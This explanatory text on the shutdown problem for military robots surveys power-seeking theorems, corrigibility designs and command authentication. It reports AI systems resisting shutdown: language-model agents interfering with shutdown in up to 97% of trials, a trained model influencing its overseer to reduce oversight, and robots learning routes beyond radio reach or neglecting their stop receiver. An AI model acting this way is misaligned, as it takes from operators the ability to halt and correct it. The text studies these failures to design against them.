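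They used a Markov decision process, a standard model that lists the possible states of the world, the actions available in each, and the probability that an action leads from one state to another. A reward function gives each state a number. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in every state, and an optimal policy yields the most reward.

Suppose the supply robot can end up in any of four states and remain there: at the depot, in the village, on a hilltop, or switched off. Each state has a different reward, and the robot maximises its average reward over an unlimited time. Rewards along the way then don't affect the average, so the robot heads for the state with the highest reward. If we assign the four rewards to the four states in every possible way, "switched off" gets the highest in a quarter of cases. The optimal policy avoids shutdown in the other three quarters, and in 99.9%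 of cases if there are 1,000 possible final states. The general proof uses similar rearrangements. For each reward function that favours shutdown, swapping the rewards of two states gives one that favours staying on.

Turner and colleagues also define power, roughly, as the average reward a machine can achieve across many different goals. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, a robot stuck in the "off" state gets 1/2 on average. A robot that stays on and can choose between two final states gets 2/3, because it can pick the better one, so staying on gives it more power.

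They apply the result to the video game Pac-Man. If a ghost catches the player, the game ends in a single final state, while a living player can still reach thousands of other states. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even though most don't resemble the game's real score.

The theorem describes perfect policies in a model with a finite number of fully observable states, while real robots have imperfect policies and see only part of their surroundings. It also depends on the robot looking ahead, because a robot that considers only the next state has no such bias if the rewards are random. The paper states that it does not prove that superintelligent machines will seek power.

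*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) partly removes the first limit by extending the result to a wide range of decision procedures, including any that depend on the expected utility of outcomes. Imperfect planning therefore does not by itself make a robot safe.

Counting reward functions is a poor way to predict what a particular robot will do, because designers do not choose goals at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but warn that it may be hard to find one that creates no harmful incentives.

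### Gallow's objection

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow accepts the assumption of random goals but argues that much less follows from it. He distinguishes between what would be valuable to have and what it is rational to pursue. A billion dollars would help him achieve his ends, but he doesn't try to become a billionaire because trying would take too much time and probably fail. Similarly, a robot that nobody could stop would complete more deliveries, but it may not be rational for the robot to try to make itself unstoppable.

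He also allows an agent to care about how it reaches a result, which he says many formal studies leave out. For example, a robot might value a delivery less if it had evaded its operator to make it. If desires of this kind are random, an agent facing a single choice between two actions is equally likely to prefer either.

Gallow does find that an agent with random desires tends to favour actions that leave less to chance. When it faces a series of decisions, it is also more likely to favour actions that leave it more choices later and, in many cases, to preserve its own desires. But favouring more choices can lead an agent to risk its own survival, as he shows with a game of Russian roulette. At each stage, the agent can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play, with a one-in-six chance of death. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. Only one plan starts with the safe option,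 while many start with playing, so if the agent picks a plan and sticks to it, it is much more likely to play.

Gallow concludes that these biases give at most weak support to the claim that a superintelligent machine would by default cause an existential catastrophe. The claim that a robot might resist being stopped is much more modest, and Gallow and Turner disagree about it less than their papers' titles suggest. Switching a robot off normally ends all its later choices, so the preference for more choices that Gallow describes usually counts against accepting shutdown. He also grants that an agent inclined to preserve its desires may not let people shut it down to change those desires.

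Other philosophers dispute parts of the reasoning. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. If so, the chess robot has no need to resist having its goal changed to checkers, but it still loses games if someone unplugs it. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* objects that the argument needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal, and finds two existing accounts inadequate. This matters less for a robot with a written utility function, because its software ranks actions by expected utility however philosophers define promotion.

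The debate about random goals is largely irrelevant to the supply robot, because its designers know what goal they gave it and can check the four premises directly. If the robot scores nothing when halted, it meets the second premise. Whether it meets the third and fourth depends on its software and its mission.

### Short missions and narrow controllers

A robot on a short mission has little to gain from protecting itself. Gallow describes an agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. It has no reason to hoard resources or develop advanced technology, because doing so would delay the delivery. A supply robot with thirty minutes left in its mission has no reason to copy itself onto other computers either.

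But in Gallow's example, nobody tries to stop the errand halfway. If the supply robot is one minute from the platoon when a halt order arrives, it can still gain the full 100 points by driving on, and it gives up almost nothing by doing so. So even on a short mission, where the robot has no reason to make elaborate preparations, it still has a reason to ignore the order. Designers also lose much of the benefit of short missions if they include later missions in the utility function. The robot that stayed in the depot to protect $1.5 million of future deliveries would have the same reason to avoid retirement.

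A better objection is that many controllers do not model their own off-switch. Suppose the supply robot's route planner models roads, fuel and shelling, but not the radio or the halt command. It cannot choose an action because that action would prevent a halt. The third premise is therefore false for this planner, and Omohundro's argument does not apply to it, however well it plans.

Learning can produce a similar result without such a model. Suppose that during training, operators halt a quarter of the runs on the open road, where the radio works, and none in a valley with poor reception. A halted run scores zero, a completed run by road scores 100, and a run through the slower valley scores 80. The road averages 75 points and the valley 80, so training favours the valley. The robot has learned to go where halt orders cannot reach it, although it has no concept of a halt. An engineer might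 think it chose the valley to avoid shells.

Engineers may also put a general-purpose AI model in charge of a narrow controller. The combined system may well represent the off-switch, because the model has learned about off-switches from its training text.

### Shutdown tests on language models

*Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* (Palisade Research, 2026) describes tests in which some agents built on large language models, which are AI systems trained on huge amounts of text, acted to prevent their own shutdown. One of these agents controlled a robot dog whose task was to patrol a room, which did not include protecting itself. This is good evidence that existing systems can behave as Omohundro predicted, even when they control a physical machine.

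The tests are less informative about how common the behaviour is. Schlatter and colleagues (2026), in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, report that some models interfered with shutdown in up to 97% of trials despite an explicit instruction not to. The rate differed substantially between models, and it also depended on how strong and clear the instruction was and where it appeared. Surprisingly, the models were less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt, which contains the standing instructions a developer normally supplies. A robot's designers would probably put a rule about shutdown there.

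Researchers also disagree about the cause. A project write-up from a short BlueDot AI safety programme reports that Google DeepMind researchers attributed the resistance to ambiguous instructions rather than self-preservation. A model told both to finish a task and to allow shutdown may misjudge which takes priority. The models' sensitivity to wording supports this explanation, but ambiguity probably doesn't fully account for the resistance. In simulated trials of the robot dog, Palisade Research found that explicit instructions to allow shutdown made resistance less frequent but did not eliminate it.

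In Omohundro's argument, a robot can resist being stopped without any desire to survive, because stopping would leave its task unfinished. A robot that fails to halt puts a villager on the road in the same danger whether it misunderstood the order or evaded it. The cause matters more to engineers, because clearer orders can correct a misunderstanding but may not remove an incentive to resist.

These tests cannot be used to estimate how often a fielded robot would resist being stopped. Testers deliberately create situations in which a model can resist, and their percentages apply only to the models and situations tested. The percentages do not apply to a vehicle that has no language model, or to one whose halt command cuts power to the motors without passing through the model.

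A model that accepts shutdown in testing may still resist when a frightened operator words the order differently. This is a particular concern for software that takes orders in plain language, like the Pentagon's planned Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator.

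## Designing a robot that accepts being stopped

A robot that scores nothing when halted has a reason to keep going, and perhaps to keep the halt order from reaching it. Designers want to remove that reason, or at least to make sure the robot cannot act on it. They are aiming for *corrigibility*, the property of accepting correction and shutdown without resisting or manipulating the people who order it. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, introduced the term and set five requirements for a machine with a shutdown button. For the supply robot, they amount to the following:

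1. It stops when the operator orders it to.
2. It does not prevent the order, for example by driving out of radio range.
3. It does not provoke the order.
4. Any machine it launches or reprograms also obeys stop orders.
5. Otherwise, it does its job.

Their broader definition adds that the machine should repair its stop mechanism if it breaks, or at least tell someone.

The third requirement, that a robot not encourage its own shutdown, may look odd, but a robot that scores more when halted than when working could drive at a crowd to make somebody halt it. A robot that honestly reports failing brakes, however, is doing what its designers want, even if the report gets it halted. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) drops the third requirement from his list because he does not assume that it is undesirable for a machine to encourage shutdown when its actions would lead to catastrophe.

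*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) summarises two more requirements from Carey and Everitt. The machine should keep people informed enough to know when to stop it, and stopping it should do no harm.

### A separate stop circuit

Engineers can give the robot a stop circuit that the main software cannot alter. The robot carries a second radio receiver with its own battery and antenna. When the receiver gets a valid stop order, it opens a switch that cuts power to the motors, and springs apply the brakes. Another switch disconnects the gun. The main computer has no connection to the circuit, so the circuit works whatever the utility function contains. Like a safety filter, it is simple enough for engineers to check thoroughly.

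Every military robot should have a circuit that shuts it down at the press of a button, and many need little else to be stopped reliably. Soares and colleagues agree that building this into a simple machine is straightforward. They think the difficulty begins when a machine can consider disabling the shutdown code, blocking the button, manipulating the people who would press it, or building other machines without buttons.

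The circuit has four main limits. First, it works only after someone sends an order and the robot receives it. The main software still chooses where the robot drives and what the operator sees on the screen, so a robot can avoid being stopped without touching the circuit, by driving into a valley with poor reception or by not showing the operator the villager. Second, the circuit stops only the machine it is wired to. If the robot has launched a small scout drone, the drone keeps flying. Third, the circuit needs maintenance, and a robot that plans its own repairs can leave a corroded antenna until last. Fourth, cutting the power is sometimes the most dangerous thing to do.

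Engineers can reduce some of these problems by forbidding routes without radio coverage or giving the operator a camera that the main software does not control. Soares and colleagues think restraints alone are the wrong approach for a very capable machine. They compare this approach to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element. They argue that it is better to build a machine that never has an incentive to resist, because a smarter-than-human one might get around limits that seemed solid to its designers. This worry hardly applies to a route planner with six possible actions, but it applies more as planners consider a wider range of actions. Researchers have made four main proposals for removing the incentive.

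### The off-switch game

A robot may accept being stopped if it is unsure what people want and treats their orders as evidence of what that is. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this as a game between a human and a robot. The robot can act at once without consulting the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off. The robot tries to maximise the human's utility but doesn't know exactly what that is.

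Suppose the robot has a drone as a possible target. Firing is worth +100 if the drone is an enemy and −100 if it is friendly, while switching off is worth 0. The robot estimates a 0.6 probability that the drone is an enemy.

value of acting = 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × (−100) = 20

value of deferring to a perfect operator = 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 0 = 60

A robot gains by deferring to a perfect operator, who allows the good shots and stops the bad ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human always chooses correctly, a robot never gains by disabling its off switch, and that it strictly prefers to wait if it thinks the action could turn out well or badly. If the switch goes off at random, the robot loses this reason to wait, because it learns nothing about the action from being switched off.

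Real operators make mistakes. If the operator chooses wrongly with probability e, whether the target is an enemy or a friend, the calculation changes:

value of deferring = 0.6 × (1 − e) × 100 + 0.4 × e × (−100) = 60 − 100e

This exceeds 20 as long as e is below 0.4. If the robot is instead 99% sure that the target is an enemy, acting is worth 98 and deferring is worth 99 − 100e, so the robot defers only if the operator errs less than 1% of the time. When gains and losses are equal, as here, the robot defers only to an operator who errs less often than the robot expects to err by acting alone.

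Giving proper weight to harming the wrong people in the utility function also makes the robot easier to stop. Suppose the robot loses 1,000 points instead of 100 for hitting a friendly aircraft. When it is 99% sure, it gets 89 points on average by acting and 99 − 109e by deferring, where e is the operator's error rate. It then defers to any operator who errs less than about 9% of the time.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give a general formula for a robot whose beliefs about the action's value follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve:

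incentive to defer = σ² × s − |μ| × c

Here μ is the value the robot expects from the action, and σ² is the variance, which measures its uncertainty. The letter s is how sharply the operator's chance of approving rises with the action's true value, and c is the probability that the operator overrules the robot's best guess. More uncertainty strengthens the incentive, while strong expectations and erratic operators weaken it. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any pattern of beliefs and human errors, because the original assumptions are typically unrealistic. The robot's choice then depends on only five statistics.

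Sometimes a machine should not defer to a person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where giving the child an off-switch would be irresponsible. The same formula could lead a robot to stop a soldier under fire from switching it off, even though his judgment is more reliable than a toddler's.

This is the proposal's most serious weakness for a weapon, because the robot's confidence may be wrong. Suppose its image classifier reports 99% certainty but is right only 80% of the time, and the operator errs 5% of the time. The robot calculates an expected value of 98 for acting and 94 for deferring, so it ignores the operator. The true values are 60 and 75, so it should defer. An overconfident robot therefore overrides a person who knows better when the stop order matters most. Designers can't solve this by making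 the robot doubt everything, because a robot with too much doubt chooses badly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the resulting loss grows with the number of actions the robot can choose from.

The robot must also already aim to serve the human's utility, which *Corrigibility Transformation* calls a difficult open problem. Soares and colleagues illustrate the danger with a machine that tries to maximise people's inner satisfaction. It would be willing to learn whether opiates or stimulants work better, but would still resist attempts to turn it off to stop it drugging people. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues add that, in their model, the human's decision is the robot's only source of information. A robot with other sources might disable the switch, gather more evidence and then decide for itself.

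A later paper, *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), makes the stop order part of the game. The robot chooses an action and whether to be on or off, and the human's message covers both. One condition is that people's preferences about the action and their preferences about shutdown must not depend on each other. A drone's operator can hardly meet this condition, since whether she wants the motors off depends on whether the drone is in the air.

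### Utility indifference

Designers can also adjust the utility function so that the robot scores the same whether or not someone stops it. *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) describes a person holding a detonator, ready to blow up an AI if it turns against humanity. An ordinary AI that planned to turn against humanity would first seize the detonator. But if being blown up scored as much as succeeding, the AI would leave the detonator alone, because skipping that step would make its plan simpler and less likely to fail.

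A fixed reward for stopping doesn't make a robot accept being stopped, because the score it expects from carrying on changes during the mission. Suppose the supply robot expects 70 points if it carries on. It gains by preventing a halt that scores zero, or by provoking one that scores 90. A score of exactly 70 removes both incentives at that moment. But just short of the platoon, the robot may expect 98 points from carrying on, and it again has a reason to prevent a halt.

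The correction must therefore change with the robot's expectations. Soares and colleagues write it as follows, with U_N for the normal utility function and U_S for one that rewards a proper shutdown:

score if not stopped = U_N

score if stopped = U_S + (expected U_N if not stopped − expected U_S if stopped)

Suppose a clean halt earns 10 points of U_S, and the robot expects to halt cleanly. If it obeys an order to stop, it scores 10 + (70 − 10) = 70, the same as it expects from carrying on when no order comes. If it ignores the order and earns no U_S, it scores 60. Soares and colleagues prove that such a robot shuts down when ordered and will not give up any points, however few, to change the chance of an order.

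Unfortunately, the robot also will not give up any points to keep the stop mechanism working. Suppose it needs to clean the antenna of its stop receiver, and the cleaning delays the delivery and loses the robot one point. Without cleaning, it could not obey a stop order, so its expected U_S falls from 10 to zero. But the correction rises by the same 10 points and cancels the loss. The robot therefore skips the cleaning, because it gains a point by doing so whether or not the order comes. Soares and colleagues describe the same fault in a machine that writes software for heavy construction equipment. The machine would accept no inconvenience to make the equipment obey shutdown commands.

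The machine may also cause a stop whenever it gets bad news. In another of their examples, it gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing for tails, so it expects 5. It can build a small arm that presses its own shutdown button on tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the expected score without a stop is 10, and the correction gives the machine the same 10 points after tails. Building the arm doubles the machine's expected score without affecting the coin. By the same logic, a supply robot could have itself stopped whenever it finds the road blocked.

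Soares and colleagues think calculating the expectations differently might fix this second fault. They find the first harder to fix, because the cancelling is central to the method. Armstrong's version avoids the first fault, but his machine still acts as if it had false beliefs and so accepts bad gambles.

In practice, the robot also needs an explicit utility function and must estimate how it would fare with and without a stop. A trained neural network may not make these estimates anywhere that engineers can find them. Armstrong points out that the calculation can require dividing zero by zero if the machine works out beforehand that one of the outcomes is impossible. He also warns that a machine that rewrites its own software may undermine the correction in other ways.

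Two proposals from 2025 try to repair the neglected stop mechanism. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* ranks several safety scores above the task score, so the task score only decides between equally safe options. For a single decision, it proves that the best policy leaves the predicted chance of a successful shutdown unchanged. A robot designed this way would not give up a working stop receiver to deliver faster. Designers have to word the ranking carefully, since Soares and colleagues had already warned that a machine told to preserve its shutdown "at all costs" might waste resources checking the switch repeatedly. *Core Safety Values* also proves that corrigibility and benefit are logically independent, so a robot may obey every stop order and still do more harm than good if nobody notices in time to send one.

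*Corrigibility Transformation* instead gives a method for converting any goal into a corrigible one, without requiring the goal to match human wishes. The method meets four of the five requirements from 2015, and an extension meets the fifth, which concerns machines the robot creates. This is a more realistic starting point for a military robot than the off-switch game, because the robot's designers know that their utility function has gaps but don't know where they are.

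### Safely interruptible learning

A robot that has no model of its off-switch can still learn from experience to avoid the places where people stop it. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong looked for learning methods that prevent this. In their example, a person shuts down a warehouse robot and carries it indoors whenever it rains. The robot therefore learns to stay inside and sort boxes, although its owner cares more about the boxes outside.

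Their solution has two parts. An interruption temporarily forces the robot to take different actions, such as standing still or stepping back from a cliff, without changing its task or rewards. The learning method must also estimate how good each action would be if nobody ever interrupted the robot again.

Two standard methods differ in exactly this respect. Both keep a table with the estimated value of every action in every situation, and after each step they move one entry towards a target:

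Q-learning target = reward + γ × value of the best next action

Sarsa target = reward + γ × value of the next action actually taken

The number γ is slightly below 1 and makes later rewards count less, but we can ignore it in this example. The supply robot can take a road worth 100 points, where operators halt a quarter of its runs, or a valley worth 80, where they never halt it. Q-learning calculates the road's value from the best next action, which halfway along is to drive on, so it values the road at 100 and the robot takes it. Sarsa includes the forced halts, so it values the road at 75 and the robot takes the valley. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that Sarsa is not. They repair Sarsa by calculating its target with an action the robot would have chosen itself, even when a halt forced a different one.

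For a robot trained with Q-learning to accept being stopped, its software must record each halt as an action imposed on the robot. If the software instead records that the robot drove on and earned no reward, the robot will learn that the road is bad. Orseau and Armstrong warn that deleting the halted runs can introduce a bias of its own.

The proof also requires the robot to explore every situation often enough to learn about it, so at first the robot must ignore some stop orders at random, which would be unacceptable in the field. On one schedule that meets this requirement, it ignores 10% of stop orders after 100 visits to a situation and still ignores 1% after 10,000. The guarantee holds fully only in the limit of endless learning. *The Veto Variable* (2026) therefore calls the guarantee specific to certain algorithms and not a general property of deployed machines.

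Designers can avoid most of this trouble by training the robot in simulation or on a closed range, then freezing what it has learned before sending it out. Orseau and Armstrong show that a robot which has found the best policy remains safely interruptible even if it obeys every stop order. Freezing also fits the UN experts' recommendation against weapons that change their own mission parameters by learning in real time. However, Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether "policy-search" methods, which adjust behaviour directly instead of filling in a table of values, can be made safe as easily. Their result also does not cover planned stops, such as an hour of maintenance every night, which the robot should prepare for.

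### Incomplete preferences

The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes training machines to have no preference about how long they keep running. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) sets out the proposal in full, which responds to a problem with making machines indifferent. Designers will rarely get a machine to value running for a short time and running for a long time exactly equally, and even if they do, the smallest improvement to the longer run gives the machine a reason to resist shutdown.

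A lack of preference need not be so fragile. Thornley compares it to choosing ice cream. Someone may have no preference between pistachio and mint, or between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, yet still prefer mint with chips to plain mint. Giving each flavor a single score cannot represent these preferences, because pistachio would need the same score as two flavors whose scores differ. Economists call such preferences incomplete.

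Thornley's machine has preferences only between "trajectories" of the same length, which are possible lives that end in shutdown after the same time. It has no preference between lives of different lengths, which by his definition means that it chooses between them at random. He proves that, under some further conditions, such a machine follows a modified version of expected utility, in which it adds up the utility of an option for each possible length and ignores how likely each length is. It behaves roughly like a person who is certain that nothing can change their chance of dying at any moment.

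Suppose the supply robot earns 10 points if someone halts it midway and 100 if it finishes. The chance of a halt is 20%. The robot can reduce that chance to 1% by damaging its radio, but this takes a little time and lowers its score by one point whether or not it is halted.

| | Leaves the radio alone | Damages the radio |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary expected utility | 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 100 = 82 | 0.01 × 9 + 0.99 × 99 ≈ 98 |
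| Thornley's sum over lengths | 10 + 100 = 110 | 9 + 99 = 108 |

Unlike an ordinary rational agent, Thornley's does not damage the radio. It could have a badly wrong goal and still leave the radio alone. Thornley therefore recommends the method as a third line of defence, in case designers fail to give a machine the right goals or a reliable aversion to resisting shutdown. He also sees an advantage over indifference, which makes a machine behave as though nobody will ever stop it, so that it invests in the distant future even when a recall is almost certain.

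This protection works only if resisting loses the robot points. Suppose radio silence saves battery power and gains the robot a point whether or not it is halted. Thornley's sum for turning off the radio is then 11 + 101 = 112, so the robot turns it off even though it isn't trying to avoid the operator. Designers need a hard constraint to keep the receiver on.

Thornley admits that a machine that ignores its chance of an early end can also be reckless. In his example, an agent can earn a user $1 by working or $2 by stealing. Stealing will almost certainly get it shut down before it can earn another $100, but the agent steals anyway, because stealing earns more both if it is shut down early ($2 rather than $1) and if it is not ($102 rather than $101). He replies that the damage is limited, since people can still shut the agent down. That is less reassuring on a battlefield, where a reckless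 robot can kill someone before the operator reacts. If its training treats destruction like any other shutdown, the robot will also ignore the chance that shelling will destroy it and kill its passengers. Designers could try counting only ordered stops as shutdowns, but they would have to check that Thornley's proofs still hold.

Early tests show that the training has some effect. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, trained programs to collect coins in small grid mazes, where pressing a button delayed shutdown. The training repeats each maze many times and scores a run as follows:

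reward = λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × (coins collected ÷ most coins possible for that length)

Here i is the number of the run, a is how many times the program has already chosen that length, k is the number of lengths available, and λ is a number below 1. Suppose λ is 0.9, there are two lengths, and the program chose the long one in each of its first four runs. In the fifth run, the long length earns 0.81 times the normal reward and the short one about 1.23 times. The program cannot remember its earlier runs, so its best strategy is to choose at random.

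In 200 unseen mazes, the programs trained to be neutral scored 0.75 to 0.77 for neutrality, where 1 means choosing between two lengths with equal probability. Conventionally trained programs scored zero. The neutral programs also collected 11% to 18% more of the coins available for the length they had picked. A small language model was even closer to neutral on multiple-choice versions of the mazes, choosing the long life in 436 of 1,000 tests and the short one in the rest.

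In the most relevant test, the language model could reduce oversight by influencing a human overseer. The conventionally trained model did so in 91 of 100 cases and the neutral one in 47. This is a large improvement, but no commander would accept a robot that undermines its operator nearly half the time. Resisting was the worse option for any given length, so a machine that followed Thornley's rule would never have chosen it. The neutral model's rate is close to chance, so it may have learned to randomise without learning the rule that was supposed to follow from that.

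Thorstad objects that solutions to the shutdown problem impose a high "safety tax", meaning the machine does its job less well. The maze results are limited evidence against him, because Cullen and colleagues measured each program's usefulness only against what it could have collected in the length of life it chose. A program that chose the short life and took a coin worth 2 got full marks, even though the long one offered a coin worth 4. Thornley argues that this loss would mostly disappear outside the laboratory, because every action there leaves some chance of every length of life, so the machine would rarely choose at random. Cullen and colleagues have not yet tested this.

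Thorstad also questions whether such an unusual design is necessary. The theorem behind Thornley's proposal assumes that a machine ranks actions only by their results, not by whether they involve tampering with the button. A designer can reject that assumption and make tampering itself count against an action. Soares and colleagues expect a clever machine to search for forms of tampering that the penalty doesn't cover. Both points have merit, and which matters more depends on the robot. Engineers can list every way a simple route planner could interfere with its radio, but not every way a general-purpose AI could mislead an operator.

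### What "stop" should mean

All four proposals assume that the robot can stop safely. Soares and colleagues ask what a machine should do if the shutdown signal comes while it is constructing a building. If it instantly lets go of its heavy machinery, it may hurt people nearby. If it first takes down whatever it has built, parts of the machine must keep running for hours or days. Military robots have the same problem in several forms.

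A flying robot cannot safely switch off in midair. A small drone that loses power 100 metres up hits the ground after about 4.5 seconds at nearly 160 km/h, ignoring air resistance. For a drone that can hover, "stop" should normally mean holding its position and then landing at a place the operator has approved. A fixed-wing aircraft has to circle instead. Neither can stay up for long, so designers must also specify what happens before the battery runs out.

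A robot that carries explosives needs separate stops for its weapon and its wheels. The weapon should return to the condition in which soldiers transport it. The robot should stay where it is, if possible away from people, and report its position so that specialists can recover it. Self-destruction is unsafe in a village, even though it may keep the explosives from the enemy.

An armoured robot that is shielding people may protect them best by standing still. If wounded soldiers are sheltering behind it, a stop order should not send it back to base. But if they are walking behind it, a sudden halt leaves them in the open, so the commander has to plan for that before the march begins.

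Designers should judge a safe state by all the harm people may suffer until help arrives. Suppose the supply robot receives a halt order on the shelled road, 50 metres from cover. In 30% of such cases someone is in its path, and driving on would hit that person one time in five. Moving to cover therefore injures 0.06 people on average. Braking at once risks only the robot, so it should brake and wait for a second order. Now suppose it carries two wounded soldiers, and a shell has a 10% chance of killing both before the second order arrives. Braking would then lead to 0.2 deaths on average, so driving to cover is the better default. The operator should therefore set the stop mode before departure, based on what the robot will carry.

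The main software should not decide when it is safe to stop. A robot told to "stop when safe" can keep driving to earn its 100 points as long as it rates every place along the road as unsafe. If the robot needs time to reach a safe state, the designers should set a maximum time and distance, and a simple backup controller should drive it there. Separate commands for "cease fire", "halt" and "move to cover" also leave the robot less to interpret. The gun can nearly always cease fire at once, even while the vehicle is still moving.

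A bad safe state also weakens the robot's reason to defer. In the off-switch game, deferring to a perfect operator had an expected value of 60 points because switching off scored zero. If switching off lost 50 points, for example because the drone would crash, deferring would be worth only 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × (−50) = 40. If switching off lost 100 points, deferring would be worth 20, no more than acting alone.

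### Matching the proposal to the controller

Whether any of the four proposals is worth the effort depends on how the robot makes decisions. For a robot controlled by a language model, clear orders may achieve more than unusual training. In the shutdown tests by Schlatter and colleagues, which Thorstad reviews, the three most capable models, GPT-5, o3 and Grok 4, had resistance rates between 88% and 95%. An instruction to allow shutdown reduced the rate to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When a Google DeepMind team also told three leading models exactly how to let the shutdown happen, the resistance disappeared. A stop order for such a robot should therefore state exactly what the robot must do. But these tests used harmless maths exercises, so the results don't justify leaving out the stop circuit.

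The table assumes that every robot has a separate stop circuit and a safe state suited to its load.

| Kind of controller | Most suitable proposal | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules or a route planner with no model of its off-switch | None beyond the stop circuit | The planner may still choose routes without radio coverage |
| Planner with a written utility function that can predict stop orders | Utility indifference, with maintenance of the stop mechanism ranked above the task | The robot may provoke a stop after bad news |
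| Controller that learns the value of actions by trial and error | Safely interruptible learning, frozen before use | The proof does not cover every learning method |
| Adviser that infers the commander's wishes and has time to ask | Off-switch game | An overconfident robot ignores an operator who knows better |
| General-purpose AI model that makes long plans | Clear stop instructions, with incomplete preferences as an experimental addition | The trained model still reduced oversight in 47% of test cases, and the theory permits recklessness |

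## Deciding whose commands to follow and which to refuse

The supply robot's stop circuit obeys any valid stop order, and its main software handles every other order, so somebody has to define "valid" for both. Suppose a villager's cart has lost a wheel and blocks the shelled road. The robot halts behind it, a truck pulls up behind the robot, and a radio message in the voice of the escort's sergeant orders the robot to "clear the road".

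Before acting, the robot has to establish whether the sergeant really sent the message, whether a sergeant may give this order, what he means by it, whether the robot can do it, and whether doing it is permitted. Briggs and Scheutz (2015), in *Sorry, I Can’t Do That*, cover most of these steps with five conditions that a robot should check before it accepts a directive:

1. *Knowledge.* Does the robot know how to do it?
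2. *Capacity.* Is the robot physically able to do it?
3. *Goal priority and timing.* Can the robot do it right now?
4. *Social role and obligation.* Does the robot's relationship to the speaker oblige it to do it?
5. *Permissibility.* Would doing it violate a norm?

A robot can understand an order without accepting it, and it should accept only orders that meet all five conditions. A military robot must first verify that the speaker is who he claims to be, which none of those conditions covers.

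### Who sent the order

Software can imitate a familiar voice, so the robot should verify the sergeant's orders with a secret key that it shares with the sergeant's radio. The radio calculates a short code from the key and the message, and sends the code with the message. The robot repeats the calculation and ignores the message if the codes differ. An enemy without the key has about one chance in 18 billion billion of guessing the right 64-bit code. The enemy could also record a genuine order and replay it later, so each message needs a serial number, and the robot rejects any message whose number it has already received.

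These checks prove which radio sent an order, but not who was holding it. If the enemy captures a sergeant's radio, the robot will accept orders sent from it until somebody cancels its key. Designers can limit the damage by making each key authorise only the orders its holder needs to give.

A stop order that is easy to give is usually easy to forge. Suppose that people need an emergency halt ten times in 1,000 missions. If soldiers must type a code first, they are too late three times, and somebody gets hurt each time. If the robot accepts a halt from any transmitter, nobody is too late, but the enemy forges a halt on 20 missions and destroys ten of the stopped robots. For robots that carry water, accepting any halt is better, because preventing three injuries matters more than losing ten robots. But if each robot carries two wounded soldiers, forged halts could kill 20 people, so requiring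 the code is better.

Most of the dilemma disappears if the soldier presses a single button and the radio adds the code, which takes a few milliseconds. A villager has no radio, so the robot also needs a stop button on its hull. An enemy could press it too, but an enemy close enough to do so could disable the robot anyway.

A key that stops the robot should not be able to restart it. Someone who stole a sergeant's radio containing that key could then halt the robot but not drive it away or switch on its gun. The thief could still leave the robot standing under fire, so every halt should alert the operator, who can check the camera and release the robot.

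### Who may give it

Briggs and Scheutz give people two kinds of authority over their robot. A supervisor can oblige it to adopt ordinary goals, and an administrator can also oblige it to adopt certain reserved goals. On the supply robot, the sergeant would be a supervisor and could tell it to halt, wait or move. Only the operator could switch on the gun, and only the commander could redraw the area in which it may fire. In one demonstration, Briggs and Scheutz's robot refused a command because the speaker lacked the necessary role.

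Under their rules, a single supervisor can oblige the robot to act, so two supervisors who want opposite things can create conflicting obligations. Rank is a poor way to settle the conflict, since the operator may be a corporal with a better view than the sergeant. A safer rule is that an order to halt or cease fire overrides any order to proceed. In other conflicts, the operator's order should take priority, because the commander has put the operator in charge of the robot.

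Whether the sergeant has the authority to give an order also depends on what he means by it. He is allowed to tell the robot to move. But if he meant that it should shoot whatever is on the road, the order would be outside his role, and it would be forbidden anyway because the gun may only be used against aircraft. The robot therefore has to check his authority again after interpreting his words.

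### What the order means

"Clear the road" has at least two plausible meanings here. The sergeant may want the robot to push the cart aside or to get out of the truck's way. Suppose the robot estimates a 70% chance that he means the cart. The penalty for pushing the cart by mistake is 100 points, because its owner may be underneath it, fixing the wheel. The penalty for moving aside by mistake is only 10 points, for lost time.

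expected cost of pushing the cart = 0.3 × 100 = 30

expected cost of moving aside = 0.7 × 10 = 7

The robot should move aside, even though the sergeant probably meant the cart. But if asking him loses only 2 points for delay, it should ask first, and move aside only if he doesn't answer. If moving aside turns out to be a mistake, the robot can easily drive back onto the road.

### Whether the robot can do it, and whether it may

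Suppose the sergeant replies that he wants the cart moved. The robot checks that it has software for pushing obstacles, that its bumper is strong enough, and that nothing more urgent prevents it from starting now. It must then check whether the order is permitted. In Briggs and Scheutz's system, a robot adopts a goal if it is obliged to and has no accepted reason to decline. The only such reason they programmed was safety, and they defined an action as unsafe if it could harm any agent.

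They demonstrated this with a Nao, a small humanoid robot, standing near an edge. The Nao sat down and stood up on command. When the instructor told it to walk forward, its sonar detected no surface ahead to step on, so it refused and gave that reason. When the instructor repeated the order, the robot refused without trying, because it had stored the missing support as a fact that made walking unsafe. The instructor then promised to catch it, and the robot walked forward.

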